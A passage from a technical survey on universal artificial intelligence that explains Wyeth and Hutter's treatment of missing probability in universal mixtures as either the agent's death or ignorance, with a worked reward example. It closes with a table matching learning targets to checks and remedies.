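*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also uses sets of measures, but to address a different problem. Some programs in a universal mixture print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Such a hypothesis might assign probability 0.5 to a record and 0.2 to each of its two possible continuations, leaving 0.1 unassigned. No algorithm can find and remove all these programs, so the mixture also leaves some probability unassigned. An agent that uses the mixture has to decide how to interpret the missing probability.

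When a hypothesis's probabilities add up to less than 1, the missing probability can be read as the chance that the history ends, which amounts to the agent's death. Alternatively, the hypothesis may leave open how the history continues, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The hypothesis then gives a set of possible measures instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy under this second reading with a Choquet integral, a form of expectation for probabilities that do not add up to 1. In their setting, this integral equals the policy's lowest expected utility over the set.

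They describe an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 ends the history with probability one half before the reward arrives. The reward in round $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth $2/3$ and always taking action 1 is worth 1. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 in every round, because that is the smallest possible reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth $4/3$ and is the better policy.

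When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation adds no reward, just as death adds none. For more general utility functions, a program that can approximate the utilities and the probabilities from below can also approximate the Choquet integral from below, but it cannot always do so for the expected utility under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism, and suggest that there may be a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

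Their proposal does not protect against a truth singular to the prior. If no hypothesis loses any probability, the set contains only the ordinary mixture, and the truth can still be singular to that mixture. Appel and Kosoy's sets, in contrast, come from the learner choosing to leave some probabilities unspecified.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

The table lists a check and a remedy for each combination of target and candidates. A learner with several targets may need more than one row. For example, an agent that chooses its own actions needs both good forecasts and exploration.

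| Target | Candidates | Check to run | Remedy to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the whole future | A countable list | Does the list include the truth, and is $\ln(1/w)$ affordable? | Positive weight on every candidate |
| Forecasts of the whole future | An uncountable class | Does a countable subset come close to every member in total variation? | If so, a mixture of that subset; if not, settle for next-observation forecasts |
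| Forecasts of the next observation | A continuous family of distributions for independent observations | Does every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of a plausible truth have positive prior probability? | A continuous prior |
| Forecasts of the next observation | No obvious list | Does a simple rival outpredict the learner by more than its weight allows? | An approximation to a universal mixture |
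| Identifying the true candidate | A countable list | Does the sum of $1-\rho_k$ diverge for every rival? | If not, a different type of observation |
| Acting well in an unknown environment | Environments without traps | Does the agent's policy keep producing evidence about the alternatives? | Thompson sampling or forced exploration |
| Acting well in an unknown environment | Environments with traps | Can safe actions provide evidence about the traps? | If so, wait for that evidence; if not, a mentor who knows the dangers |
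| Acting well when only part of the environment is predictable | Models that give sets of distributions | Is some model true, and is its worst case worth having? | Worst-case planning over the sets |
| Acting on hypotheses that may stop predicting | Programs that may never print another symbol | Do the probabilities of the continuations add up to less than 1? | An explicit choice between death and ignorance |
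| Learning another agent's values | Reward functions with a behavioural model | Do two reward functions produce the same behaviour measure? | If so, observation in a sufficiently different situation |
| Predicting agents that are also learning | Strategies in a repeated game | Does the class contain the best responses to beliefs over it? | A class closed under best responses, or players who choose smoothly |
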